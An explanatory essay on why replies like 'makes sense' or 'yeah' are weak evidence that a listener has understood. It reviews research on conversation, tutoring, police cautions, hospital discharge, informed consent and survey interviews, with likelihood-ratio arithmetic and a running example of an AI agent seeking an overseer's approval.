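# Why listeners' claims of understanding are weak evidence of comprehension

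## What does a listener claim by saying "I understand"?

A listener makes a claim of understanding when they say they have followed an explanation without showing what they took from it. "I see", "okay", "makes sense" and a nod all count. Sociologists, psychologists and education researchers have studied how people use such replies and how well they match what listeners can do afterwards. The match is often poor, and the person explaining tends not to notice. This matters when somebody acts on the reply, as when a teacher moves on because the class said yes or, more recently, when an AI system describes what it plans to do and waits for a person to approve.

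Suppose an AI agent manages a company's databases. It tells its overseer (the person responsible for approving, correcting or stopping it) that it wants to switch off a nightly clean-up job because the job would delete records still needed for an audit. The overseer answers, "makes sense, go ahead."

In that answer, saying "go ahead" is enough to give permission, but "makes sense" is a claim that the overseer understands, and it may be false. *Assent* here means the whole reply, or any yes or nod after an explanation. Because the permission and the claim come together, the agent can easily take the permission as proof that the claim is true.

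### What there is to understand

Whether the claim is true depends on what comprehension means. For practical purposes, a listener comprehends an explanation if they can use it, that is, if they can restate it, make predictions from it, and see what would change the decision.

Restating is the easiest of these. The overseer could tell a colleague, in their own words, that the agent is stopping the nightly clean-up so that the auditors can still find their records. Someone with a good memory can come close to doing this by rearranging the agent's sentence.

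Predicting the consequences requires more. While the job is off, all the old records pile up, including the ones no auditor wants, and storage starts to fill. The job also stays off until someone turns it back on, which the agent's message did not mention. An overseer who has understood can work this out, or at least see that there is something to ask.

Understanding also includes knowing which facts would change the yes to a no. If the auditors already have a copy of the records, there is no reason to touch the job. If the job also removes customer data that the company has promised to delete, switching it off does harm, and it would be better to keep only the audited records. An overseer who cannot name any such fact knows that the agent has a reason but cannot judge whether it is a good one.

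A person might manage the restatement and half the predictions but nothing else, and it would be odd to insist on a yes-or-no answer about whether they have understood. How much they need to understand depends on what the understanding is for. A technician who only has to ignore tomorrow's storage warning needs to know that the job is off on purpose. The overseer, who is there to catch bad plans, needs to know what would make this one bad.

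*Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction* (Mondada, 2011) traces the view of understanding as an ability to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle. Wittgenstein advised against thinking of understanding as a mental process and pointed to the circumstances in which people say "Now I know how to go on". Under Ryle's distinctions, "understand" is an achievement verb like "win", which reports a result. A listener can sincerely say "I understand" and be wrong, just as a runner can sincerely say "I won" and be wrong.

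### Claiming and demonstrating

Harvey Sacks, the sociologist whose lectures of 1964 to 1972 launched conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), drew a distinction central to this subject, between claiming understanding and demonstrating it. In an example that Sacks made up and Mondada reproduces, one person asks where another is staying and is told "Pacific Palisades", a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. The questioner might reply "oh at the west side of town" or "oh Pacific Palisades". The remark about the west side *demonstrates* understanding, because the questioner has to know where Pacific Palisades is to make it. Repeating the name only *claims* understanding, since a visitor who had never heard of the place could do the same.

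A demonstration can also show that the listener has misunderstood. If the questioner had said "oh in the center of town", the other person could have corrected the mistake immediately. The overseer could say "Makes sense" with or without understanding the request, but a more specific reply would show which. "Fine, but turn it back on once the auditors have their copies" would show that the overseer had connected the job to the audit and seen that the reason was temporary. "Good, those records should have gone months ago" would show that the overseer thought they were approving the deletion.

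In *Claims and demonstrations of understanding in whole class interactions*, Ingram and Andrews analysed transcripts of 39 secondary-school mathematics lessons in England. In one lesson, a teacher asks whether the method for multiplying fractions makes sense, the students say "yeah", and the teacher turns to another pupil's method without anyone learning how the students understood the first. In just over 40% of such checks, the teacher did not wait for an answer, and whenever no answer came, the lesson continued as if the class had said yes.

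Demonstrations of understanding slowed the lesson down. Another teacher asked a pupil to explain "isosceles", and the pupil correctly mentioned two equal angles but wrongly added two perpendicular lines. The teacher immediately asked what "perpendicular" meant. If the teacher had instead asked "do you know what isosceles means?", the pupil could have honestly answered yes and kept the mistake.

Ingram and Andrews avoid saying what any pupil understood. Conversation analysts study what people do with words like "understand" without assessing the pupil's state of mind, so these transcripts cannot show how often a claim of understanding is true. Finding that out requires studies that also measured what students knew, such as the research on tutoring.

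A short "yeah" may not amount to a claim. Jefferson, in the *Subject Index* to Sacks's lectures, summarises one from 1970 as holding that a listener's "yeah" does not mean "I understand what you said", and shows only that the listener noticed a place where some comment was due. In the entry for a 1971 lecture, however, "uh huh" conveys at least that the listener heard, and maybe that they understood. A busy overseer can use "makes sense" in the same way as "yeah", to say something when a reply is due. Mondada notes that people also say they understand for other purposes, such as bringing a task to a close.

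People who judge a claim of understanding face to face can use more than the words. In *Exhibiting understanding*, Hindmarsh, Reynolds and Dunne (2011) studied supervisors in a student dental clinic, where a trainee's misunderstanding can affect real patients. The supervisors considered what a student said, the timing of the student's talk, and what the student's body was doing. An agent that reads a typed "makes sense" has little besides the words to judge by.

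### "Sufficient for current purposes"

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) gives the best-known account of how conversation runs so smoothly on such thin claims. It draws on a large collection of recorded British conversations. Most earlier theories had assumed that whatever a speaker says becomes shared knowledge immediately, or at least does so unless there is some sign of trouble. Clark and Schaefer argued that people also look for positive evidence. In their model, every contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of *believing* that they understand it, and the speaker notices this evidence and comes to believe so too. The content joins their common ground, the stock of things that both take for granted, only after both phases are complete.

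In one of the recordings, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, and replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". The "oh" shows the questioner that the other man thinks he has understood. The answer itself is better evidence, because a reply like "about six hundred pounds a month" would have shown the questioner that he hadn't.

Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence that a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest:

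1. Continued attention: the listener keeps looking and listening, and raises no problem.
2. A relevant next contribution: the listener goes on to whatever should come next, as with an answer after a question.
3. Acknowledgement: a nod, "uh huh" or "yeah".
4. Demonstration: the listener shows all or part of what they took the speaker to mean, for instance with a paraphrase.
5. Display: the listener repeats all or part of the utterance word for word.

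"Makes sense" is an acknowledgement, in the middle of the list. The list ranks repetition highest, whereas Sacks treated a bare repeat as the model of a mere claim. This conflict mostly disappears when we consider what the listener might have got wrong. A listener who reads back a telephone number removes the risk of having misheard it. But the risk with the agent's explanation is that the overseer has missed the point, and an overseer could copy out the whole message without grasping the point. Clark and Schaefer also treat hearing an utterance correctly and understanding what the speaker meant as separate states.

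A speaker should want enough evidence for both sides to believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991) restate this criterion in *Grounding in communication* after conceding that understanding can never be perfect. Complicated messages and demanding purposes call for stronger evidence. For example, a caller to directory enquiries and the operator set a higher standard for names and numbers than friends need for gossip. People also try to keep their joint effort down, so they seldom offer more evidence than the occasion seems to need.

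This works well in ordinary talk, partly because mistakes tend to surface a moment later. In another of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a man asks who "evaluates" a property, and the woman he is talking to names the building society's surveyor. He sees from her answer that she misunderstood the question, and explains that he meant who decides the asking price. In the clean-up case, the exchange ends when the overseer says "go ahead" and the job runs next, so a misunderstanding has no chance to surface first. The two parties may still have fully met the criterion, which requires only that both *believe* the overseer understood.

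The word "current" is also a problem, because an overseer with forty requests waiting may have the current purpose of getting through them, and a glance at the message is sufficient for that. The company appointed the overseer for a more demanding purpose. Clark and Schaefer were describing how people talk, so they didn't need to say which purpose should take priority. It is also not obvious that a machine could adopt their model. Traum assessed it as a design for computer collaboration and thought its main ideas were important for both designers and the systems themselves, but found its specific details poorly suited to direct implementation.

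### How weak is weak?

Some arithmetic makes "weak evidence" precise. What counts is how much more often a yes comes from listeners who understood than from listeners who did not:

likelihood ratio = P(yes given understood) / P(yes given not understood)

A yes is weak evidence of understanding if listeners who did not understand say it almost as often as those who did. This is easy to miss when looking only at the top of the fraction, because nearly everyone who understands says yes. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of listeners who understood say yes, and so do 80% of those who did not. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125. The agent multiplies this ratio by its prior odds. If those were 1 to 1, they become 1.125 to 1, which is a probability of 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%. Head counts give the same result. Of 200 listeners, half of whom understood, 90 who understood and 80 who did not say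 yes, so about 53% of the 170 who say yes understood.

On the same figures, a "no" is much stronger evidence than a "yes". It comes from 10% of those who understood and 20% of those who did not, so it halves the odds that the listener understood, lowering the probability from 50% to 33%. Asking again after a "yes" barely helps. The agent would need nineteen independent yeses to get from 50% to 90%, and one person's second "yes" is hardly independent of their first.

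A yes can still be true most of the time. If nine in ten listeners understand explanations of this kind, then about 91% of yeses are true. But the agent could have estimated 90% before the overseer answered, so the yes raises the estimate by only about one percentage point.

The ratio also explains why demonstrations are useful. A demonstration is a response that someone who had not understood would be unlikely to produce, so the denominator is small. If 60% of the overseers who understood could name a fact that would make switching off the job a mistake, and only 5% of the others could, the ratio is 12. Naming such a fact would then raise the probability that an overseer understood from 50% to 92%. Teach-back, or asking listeners to explain the matter in their own words, relies on the same difference.

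### Mistaken or concealing

A *false yes* is assent from a listener who has not understood. The overseer might give one because they mistakenly believe they understand. The message seemed clear when they read it, and they would say the same to a friend in private, but they have confused the clean-up job with the backups. Or they might know that they have no idea which job the agent means, and say "makes sense" anyway because asking a question would be slow or embarrassing.

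In Clark and Schaefer's terms, a listener who accepts an utterance gives evidence of believing that they understand it. The mistaken overseer holds that belief wrongly, while the concealing overseer gives the evidence without holding the belief. The agent sees the same four words from both, and both increase the denominator of the fraction, but they need different treatment. Making it easier to admit confusion might help the overseer who is hiding it. It would not help the mistaken overseer, who feels no confusion and will discover the misunderstanding only by trying to explain the plan or predict what it does.

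## How well do answers to "Do you understand?" track what students know?

The likelihood ratio of 1.125 above used invented figures. One-to-one tutoring is a good source of real ones, because tutors constantly ask students whether they understand, and the students later take exams. A group of psychologists in Memphis recorded dozens of tutoring sessions and compared the students' answers with their exam results. How often a student said yes barely predicted how well that student did.

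### The fifth step

Tutors tend to ask the question at a particular moment. Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995), in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring*, analysed two sets of recordings. In one, graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods. In the other, high-school students tutored seventh-graders who were having trouble with algebra. A question from the tutor often set off the same five steps:

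1. The tutor asks a question.
2. The student answers it.
3. The tutor gives short feedback, often just "uh-huh".
4. The tutor and the student improve the answer together.
5. The tutor checks whether the student understands the answer.

Classroom teachers normally stop after the third step.

In one session, a tutor asked a student what a factorial design is (an experiment that varies two or more factors at once), and the student replied that it has two variables. After an "uh-huh", the tutor began a fuller definition, "two or more independent variables and one", and paused for the student to supply "dependent variable". The tutor then asked "Do you see that?", and the student said "uh-huh".

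By then the definition was mostly the tutor's. The student had left out "or more" and "independent", and the tutor added both without mentioning that anything was missing. This was typical of the tutors, who asked the questions and then contributed more to the answers than the students did. They openly acknowledged only 24% of students' mistakes. So the student's last "uh-huh" often applied to an answer that the tutor had mostly supplied, and sometimes to one that had replaced the student's own without comment.

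At the fifth step, the tutor could have found out whether the student had understood. But 92% of the time, tutors just asked something like "Do you understand?", "Do you follow?" or "Okay?", which psychologists call *comprehension-gauging questions*. Another 7% of the time, they asked an easy follow-up question that tested the student a little. They very rarely asked a hard question or set a new problem.

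One tutor asked a student whether they had any trouble with a certain kind of algebra word problem. The student said, "Not really." Tutors usually accept such an answer, but this one asked again and, when the student stuck to it, suggested doing a problem anyway. The problem said that Dan earned 56 dollars, twice as much as Jim, and the tutor asked for the equation. The student answered, "I can't write the equations."

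Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994) reported in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* that tutors usually took a yes at face value and went on to the next topic. Most of the topics, examples and questions in both sets of recordings (67% in research methods, 79% in algebra) came from a "curriculum script", a list that the tutor meant to work through with any student, so a yes let the tutor move to the next item.

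### What 44 sessions showed

Person and colleagues used the research-methods recordings to test whether the answers to these questions reflected what students knew. All 27 undergraduates in the course took part for credit, so the group ranged from A students to D students. The three tutors knew the subject well but had tutored only occasionally. Each student had two sessions of about an hour, with a different tutor each time, on topics the instructor knew students found difficult, such as t-tests and statistical interactions. Sound problems ruined ten of the 54 recordings, leaving 44 to transcribe.

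On average, 35% of the tutors' questions checked whether the student understood. *Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) reports that the tutors asked about 95 questions per session, so a typical student heard roughly 33 of these checks, or one every two minutes, though the share varied a great deal from session to session. Students said yes to 57% of the checks and no to 7%, and didn't answer the other 36%.

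The researchers then compared each student's replies with their exam scores and final grade. They also sorted students' answers to the tutors' substantive questions by quality and made the same comparison. If a tutor asked what a t-test is, a student who said that it determines whether the means of two groups differ would get credit for a complete answer. "Ya know, two samples and all" would count as vague, and "It tells you if there is an interaction" would count as wrong.

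The table gives the correlations Person and colleagues reported. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two figures do not rise or fall together. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| What the student did | Correlation with exam scores | Correlation with final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes to comprehension-gauging questions | .07 | .05 |
| Said no to comprehension-gauging questions | .42* | .20 |
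| Gave complete answers to substantive questions | .32 | .43* |
| Gave vague, wrong or no answers to substantive questions | −.52* | −.49* |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. That share is 27% for poor answers and exam scores, and 0.5% for yes answers and exam scores.

Surprisingly, students who more often said "I don't understand" did better in the exams. A tutor who worried about them, rather than about the students who never admitted confusion, would have been worrying about the wrong people.

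Person and colleagues also broke down the yeses by grade. A students said yes to 46% of the checks, B students to 62%, C students to 61%, and those with a C− or a D to 52%. For a tutor trying to tell an A student from one in the lowest group, the likelihood ratio of a single yes is 0.46 / 0.52, or about 0.88, so a yes is very slight evidence that the student is in the lowest group.

The rise and fall in these figures is weak evidence that the best students knew what they had missed while the weakest were too lost even to pretend. The curve was only marginally significant (p < .10), and Person and colleagues called for more research to verify it. Only four students finished the course with an A and four with less than a C, so a couple of talkative students could have skewed either end of the curve. Graesser and colleagues overstated the result a year later when they described the same curve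 as "significantly curvilinear". When the A students didn't say yes, they probably said nothing most of the time, since nos were rare overall.

### Questions that students ask

If the replies don't help, a tutor might hope to learn something from the questions students ask unprompted, which are plentiful in tutoring. Graesser and Person estimated that a given student asks about one question every nine hours (0.11 an hour) in an ordinary classroom. Across their two sets of tutoring sessions, the average was 26.5 an hour, about 240 times as many.

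The number of questions students asked was still a poor guide to what they knew. In the first half of the research-methods course, students who asked more questions tended to get lower exam scores (a correlation of −.56), but in the second half the correlation was only −.12. The reason is unclear, because by then the topics had changed and the students had got used to being tutored. Whatever the reason, a tutor could not safely conclude that a student with no questions had no problems. Similarly, the overseer in the clean-up example might approve a whole morning's requests without asking a question, whether they had understood all of them or none.

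The students' own questions were better evidence of what they knew. Those who asked a larger share of "why", "how" and "what if" questions did better in the exams (.44) and in the course (.58). Students asked only about eight such questions an hour, though, so a tutor would have little evidence to use. Over half of the students' questions sought to confirm something, as in "Doesn't a factorial design have two independent variables?" A question like this serves as a demonstration of understanding, because it shows the tutor what the student believes.

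### Why better students say no more often

An experiment on physics students makes the link between saying no and doing well look less odd. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight people teach themselves Newtonian mechanics from a standard textbook, which took each between 8 and 29 hours. When they reached the chapter on forces, the students studied three worked examples while saying their thoughts aloud. They then solved problems, some much like the examples and some harder. The researchers split them into the four who did best, who averaged 82%, and the four who did worst, who averaged 46%.

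While studying an example, the good students said an average of 9.3 times that they did not follow something. The poor students said so an average of 1.1 times, even though they had more to be confused about. Claims to have understood, like "okay" or "I can see now how they did it", made up 85% of the poor students' remarks about their own understanding, compared with 53% of the good students'.

In an example about a block hanging from strings, the textbook tells the reader to treat the knot where the strings meet as "the body". This is the key to the problem because the forces have to add up to zero at the knot, but the book does not explain the choice. Three of the four good students stopped there and said they were puzzled, while none of the poor students did. The poor students got stuck only on equations, and they tended to say something general like "Well, what should you do here?" The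 good students asked about the physics, for instance whether there would be any acceleration due to gravity.

The good students followed 85% of their admissions of confusion with an attempt to explain the difficulty to themselves, and the poor students 60% of theirs. This may be why saying "I don't understand" goes with high marks, since students who notice a gap can fill it before the exam. Before studying the examples, both groups could state the same amount of the theory, an average of 5.5 out of 12 components of Newton's laws. After working through the examples, the good students had added three more, and the poor students almost none.

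Another possible reason, suggested by Person and colleagues following an earlier argument by Miyake and Norman, is that people need to know a certain amount about a subject before they can tell what they are missing. For example, a student has to know roughly what a "body" is in mechanics to find it odd that a knot counts as one. The two explanations are compatible, and data from eight students can't distinguish them. With just four students in each group, the difference in admitted confusion was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance which group will come out higher.

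Even so, the physics experiment helps explain why students say they understand when they don't. In the tutoring study, Person and colleagues could not tell whether students said yes because they thought they understood or because they were being polite. The physics students had no tutor to be polite to. They were talking to themselves, with an experimenter listening, and the weaker ones still mostly said that everything was fine. They seem to have mistakenly believed that they understood, and such poor self-monitoring is common well beyond physics.

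A student who says "I don't understand main effects" very probably does not understand them, but over a term that student is likely to be one of those who catch their own mistakes. A tutor can explain main effects again and also keep a closer eye on any student who has not reported any confusion all month.

### What a course grade cannot show

Person and colleagues concluded that students' answers to comprehension-gauging questions are "misleading". Their data support something a little weaker.

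The sessions that could be transcribed include only 25 of the 27 students, a sample too small to estimate the correlations precisely. The measured correlation of .07 between saying "yes" and doing well is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −.33 and .45, so a moderate link could exist without showing up. For "no", the measured correlation is .42, and the compatible range runs from barely above zero to about .70.

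The exams were also a poor measure of whether students had understood the tutoring, because they covered the whole course and only 10% of the 150 questions concerned material from the sessions. The final grade was an even less direct measure, since lab reports and homework made up most of it. A student might correctly say they understood an explanation of t-tests and then do badly on the 90% of questions that the sessions didn't cover, so the study does not show that any particular "yes" was false.

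Every yes could have been true. Suppose the tutors kept explaining until each student understood, taking longer with the weaker ones. Then A students and D students would say yes equally often, all of them would be right, and the correlation with exam scores would be zero. The students' answers to questions about the material could still predict their exam scores, because those answers included first attempts, made before the tutor helped. To rule this out, researchers would have to test students on the same point immediately after they said yes. The algebra student who could not write the equation is only one example of what such a test can reveal.

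The comparison with substantive answers is slightly unfair for a similar reason. Answering "What is a t-test?" is a lot like sitting an exam, so people who do one badly tend to do the other badly too. But that similarity is what makes such questions useful to a tutor. The tutors asked each student dozens of them in an hour, and the answers carried information about the student's knowledge that no one could detect in the yeses.

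### Tutors rarely notice

A student's worthless "yes" would do little harm if tutors discounted it. After an hour with one student, they can also draw on the student's wrong answers, hesitations and questions. Several experiments have tested how well tutors use this evidence by asking them what their student believes.

Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, had eleven biology or nursing undergraduates teach 22 eighth-graders about blood circulation. Twice during each session, the student drew blood's path through the body and explained it aloud. Meanwhile, the tutor drew and explained the path as they thought *the student* understood it. Equipment failures left fifteen tutor-student pairs to analyse.

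Tutors correctly described a student's understanding 82% of the time when the student knew that blood makes one loop through the lungs and another through the rest of the body, but only 15% of the time when the student had some other picture, such as a single loop. They did well with the first group largely because they credited students with the correct picture in 77% of all cases, not because of insight into what each student thought. They detected only 7% of the specific false beliefs that came out in the students' drawings and explanations.

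With two drawings from each of the fifteen pairs, the percentages fit these counts. Students had the correct picture 17 times, and tutors recognised this 14 times. Students had a flawed picture 13 times, and tutors thought it was correct 9 times. The likelihood ratio of a tutor's belief that the student was correct is therefore (14/17) / (9/13), or about 1.2. Learning that the tutor believed this would raise the probability that the student had the correct picture from 57% to 61%. The ratio is very close to that of the invented yes in the first section, even though it comes from the considered opinions of tutors who had been teaching the students face to face.

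Jeong and colleagues concluded that tutors seem to assume that students know whatever someone has told them. The researchers later suggested that tutors start from their own correct understanding and assume the student shares it. A tutor who knows that blood makes two loops, and has just said so, finds it hard to imagine that a student who nodded still pictures one loop.

Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, a German group, repeated the exercise with the same subject and similar drawings in *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment* (2010). Twenty-two biology students each tutored one seventh-grader in a session that lasted about three hours, including tests. At the end, 36% of the children drew a correct picture of the circulation, but the tutors believed 82% would. The tutors also predicted how their pupil would answer each item on a multiple-choice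 test. They expected wrong answers on 26% of the items, but the children got 43% wrong.

Tutors who knew more about the circulation judged their pupils more accurately (correlations of .47 and .48 on the two measures). Knowing the subject well seems to help tutors recognise a beginner's mistakes. The researchers also found that children whose tutors judged them accurately had learned more (.59), and took this as a sign that accurate assessment improves tutoring. That may be so, but the same correlation would appear if assessment made no difference, because a tutor who assumes that every child has understood will be right about the children who have.

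### Does experience help?

Professional teachers might do better than these tutors, who were all students themselves. In *Does Teaching Experience Help?*, Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2011) compared 25 university students with 21 biology teachers, who had taught for an average of 13 years. They scored each child's picture of the circulation from 0 to 11, counting 10 and 11 as correct, and scored the tutor's version of that picture the same way.

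At the end of the session, the children who worked with a teacher scored 8.05 on average, and the teachers thought they deserved 10.00. The children who worked with a university student scored 7.84, and their tutors thought they deserved 10.12. Both groups of tutors therefore believed that the typical child had got it right. They overestimated the children's scores by about two points, with no significant difference between the groups.

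More time with the child did not make the estimates more accurate either. The student tutors overestimated by about one point halfway through the session and by more than two at the end, while the teachers overestimated by roughly two points throughout. The tutors as a whole grew more confident in their judgement, rating its accuracy at 2.33 out of 4 for the halfway point and 2.93 for the end. A possible reason is that each explanation gives the tutor one more thing to assume the child knows.

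Experience did make the teachers better judges of their own accuracy. Those who rated their assessments as more accurate had made smaller errors (the correlation between confidence and error was −.56 at the end of the session), while the correlation among the student tutors was zero. The teachers were also better at judging how many of the concepts a child would know, but not at working out how the child understood the system as a whole.

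Experienced tutors ask more questions and explain less, which reveals more of a pupil's errors. In *Benefits for Processes Cause Decrements in Outcomes*, Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2013) tried teaching beginners to do the same. They randomly assigned 20 of 39 student tutors to a 45-minute course on avoiding long explanations, asking more questions, and using hints to respond to what the pupil said. The trained tutors drew out an average of 71 gaps and errors per session, compared with 32 for the untrained tutors. Both groups then predicted their pupil's answers on a 16-item test. The trained tutors predicted an average of 8.05 answers correctly, and the untrained tutors 8.21.

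The trained tutors had more than twice as much evidence of what their pupils did not know, but it made no difference to their judgement. The researchers think the new way of teaching took up so much of the tutors' attention that they could not keep track of the answers. They point out that the tutors who heard the most errors predicted worst. But a pupil who makes many errors may just be harder to predict, especially for a tutor who tends to expect correct answers.

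Jeong and colleagues had a more hopeful result with a cruder method. After one session of teaching however they liked, their tutors taught a second child using only prompts that carried no information about the subject. The child had to do the explaining, so the tutors could not mistake their own explanations for the child's knowledge. The tutors credited every child with the correct picture in the free sessions, but did so only 65% of the time in the prompting sessions. They also noticed 70% of what the children had missed, up from 54%. Practice or luck could account for some of the improvement, because the prompting sessions always came second and equipment failures left data from only five pairs in the free sessions.

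## What happens when people who say they understood are tested on the spot?

Police officers in England and Wales must caution every suspect they interview, and many then ask whether the suspect has understood. Asking suspects who say yes to explain the caution tests their claim more directly than the tutoring data, in which researchers compared students' claims of understanding with their results on an exam that was mostly about other things.

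The police caution is 37 words long. Officers first tell suspects that they do not have to say anything, and end by saying that anything they do say may become evidence. In the middle sentence, which is the hard one, officers warn that suspects may harm their defence if they keep quiet now about something they later rely on in court. Someone who understands only the first part might stay silent, give an alibi at trial, and find that the silence counts against them.

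Fenner, Gudjonsson and Clare (2002), in *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales) among suspects*, tested 30 suspects at a police station and 24 people at a job centre in the same area, matching the two groups for intellectual ability. After hearing the caution as the police would give it, 52 of the 54 said they had fully understood it, but none of those 52 had. Even under the best conditions the researchers could arrange, only six of the 54 (11%) showed full understanding. Earlier, Clare, Gudjonsson and Harari (1998), in *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales)*, let people work through the caution one sentence at a time. About one in ten members of the general public and about six in ten A-level students could explain it.

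These figures give the denominator of the likelihood ratio, P(yes given not understood). It is 52/54, or 96%, if the two people who did not claim full understanding also lacked it, and 100% if they did understand. The numerator, P(yes given understood), is unknown because hardly anyone understood. But it cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04, and a yes would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 51% at best. With only 54 people, the true rate of false yeses could be as low as 87%, but the ratio would still be below 1.15.

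"Full" understanding is a strict standard, though, because a suspect who grasped the right to silence but missed the warning would fail. Explaining a legal formula aloud is also harder than following it, and Heini (2022), in *‘Basically, I’m gonna ask you a load of questions’*, points out that a suspect who explains the caution badly may only be unable to put it into words. An easier test would have confirmed some of the claims of understanding that were counted as false.

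Heini studied recordings of 19 real interviews with suspects aged 17 and 18. In one, a 17-year-old said he knew what the police caution meant. When the officer asked him to explain it, he paused for 1.7 seconds and then said something about a robbery, the offence he was being interviewed about. *An analysis of how the police ‘caution’ is presented to juvenile suspects*, which covers 38 cautions, likewise found that young suspects often claimed to understand and then could not show that they did.

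Many officers seem to know this. In 13 of Heini's 19 interviews, the officer explained the caution in their own words without first asking whether the suspect had understood it. Three of the 13 then moved on without any check, as if their own version could not be misunderstood. One officer told Heini that suspects "normally got it wrong" when asked to explain the caution, and that explaining it to them let the officer prove they understood their rights. The tutors in the blood-circulation experiments made the same mistake when they assumed that a child knew whatever the tutor had just said.

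### Going home from the emergency department

Patients leaving hospital have a practical reason to admit confusion, since they are about to look after themselves. Researchers in two health systems interviewed 140 adults, either patients or their main caregivers, after discharge from an emergency department. Each person rated their understanding of the diagnosis and its cause, the care given in the department, the care needed afterwards, and the instructions about when to return. The researchers then compared each person's recall with the medical record.

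About 78% of patients had an incomplete understanding of at least one of the four topics, and 51% of two or more. When their understanding was deficient, they noticed any difficulty only 20% of the time. Over a third of the gaps concerned care after leaving, which patients have to manage without a nurse to correct them, while only 15% concerned the diagnosis.

If "no difficulty" counts as a yes, about 80% of the people who had not understood said yes, so the likelihood ratio can be at most 1 / 0.80, or 1.25. To calculate it exactly, we would need to know how often people who *had* understood reported difficulty. If 10% of them did, the ratio would be 1.125, the same as for the imaginary listeners.

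The researchers counted anything short of complete agreement with the record as a deficiency. A patient may also have failed to recall an instruction because nobody gave it. Engel, one of the researchers, largely blamed the setting. In the trade article *Majority of emergency patients don't understand discharge instructions*, she calls the emergency department "at best, loud and confusing" and says staff probably spend too little time explaining.

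*Patients Understanding of their Diagnosis and Treatment Plans During Discharge* reports that about half of the patients said they understood their condition, while only 7% could name their drugs. Comparing these figures can overstate the gap between claimed and actual understanding, because the claim was about the condition and the test was about the drugs. A patient can understand that they have pneumonia without remembering the name of the antibiotic.

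### Signing a consent form

People who join a clinical trial usually sign a consent form. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents and guardians who consented for them, had understood. About 76% knew they could withdraw at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they got (randomisation). The figures had not improved in 30 years. *PLOS ONE* retracted an updated meta-analysis (*Retraction*, 2025), so the older figures are still the ones to use.

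On these numbers, nearly half of the people in trials had agreed to take part without understanding randomisation. This figure is P(not understood given yes), but calculating the likelihood ratio requires the rate of false yeses, P(yes given not understood). To estimate that, researchers would have to include people who read the form and refused. A few of the studies did, including one of 78 Danish heart-attack patients who had turned a trial down, but the pooled percentages do not separate them from the people who agreed. The pooled studies also measured what people understood without recording whether they claimed to understand it.

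Results also depend heavily on what researchers ask. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, whether they had watched a video or read a form. About 35% correctly answered the one question that required an inference. A researcher who asked only for facts would have concluded that nearly everyone understood. A single inferential question is weak evidence, but we would expect this gap if restating an explanation is easier than predicting from it.

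Claims of understanding are sometimes true. In *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, a study of research on diabetes in pregnancy, every participant felt she understood random allocation very well, and all of them did understand it. Since nobody misunderstood, the result cannot show what a participant who had misunderstood would have said.

One consent study provides enough data to calculate a full likelihood ratio, although for the doctor's opinion and not the patient's claim. In *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025) questioned patients at a Leipzig hospital after a discussion with an anaesthetist that typically lasted about 16 minutes. Patients had to name their type of anaesthesia, at least one risk, and the possible alternatives. Of the 366 patients with usable answers, 169 got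 everything right and 197 got something wrong.

The anaesthetists believed that 95.3% of the patients who could answer all three questions had understood, and 94.4% of those who could not. The ratio is 0.953 / 0.944, or 1.01, so learning that the anaesthetist thought a patient had understood would raise the probability that the patient could answer all three from 46.2% to only 46.4%. The tutors' ratio for the drawings of the circulation was higher, at about 1.2.

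### Ordinary words, different meanings

Difficult wording could explain why people misunderstand legal warnings and medical forms. Survey interviews are a useful comparison because the questions are so plain. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, had professional interviewers phone 227 people across the United States and ask ten questions from government surveys, such as how many bedrooms they had and whether they had bought household furniture in the past year.

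Everyone answered the same questions twice, about a week apart. In the first interview, the interviewer read out each question and refused to explain it. If someone asked what a word meant, the interviewer might say, "Whatever it means to you." The second interview followed the same rule for 118 people, but for the other 109, the interviewer could say anything that would help them understand the question as the survey's designers meant it.

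People who said they had bought something also listed what they had bought. Only 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions without explanations, compared with 95% with them. When an interviewer asked one respondent about expenses for "inside home maintenance or repair services", the respondent mentioned some plumbing work instead of answering yes or no. The interviewer explained that only work done by someone they had paid counted. It turned out that the household had done the plumbing themselves and that nobody else had ever worked inside the house.

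Schober and Conrad had found the same problem in a 1997 laboratory experiment, which Conrad summarises in *Conversational Interviewing*. The respondents answered questions about fictional people, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was whether Pat had more than one job. Respondents were almost always right if Pat babysat for one family, but many were wrong if Pat babysat for several, because the official definition counts all that babysitting as one job. In unclear cases like this, letting the interviewer explain raised accuracy by almost 60%.

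These people had answered the question without saying "I understand". Clark and Schaefer call this kind of evidence a relevant next contribution. An answer such as "yes, a sofa and a lamp" even looks like a demonstration, and it would be one if the interviewer knew what the person was counting as furniture and compared it with the definition, which leaves out lamps. When the interviewer records only the "yes", the data don't show the misunderstanding.

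Before the second interview, respondents who could get explanations were told that official definitions might differ from their own and that they should ask if they had the slightest doubt. Conrad and Schober transcribed 17 of these interviews, covering 165 questions. Respondents asked for clarification on only six questions, yet 35 of their answers differed from the week before.

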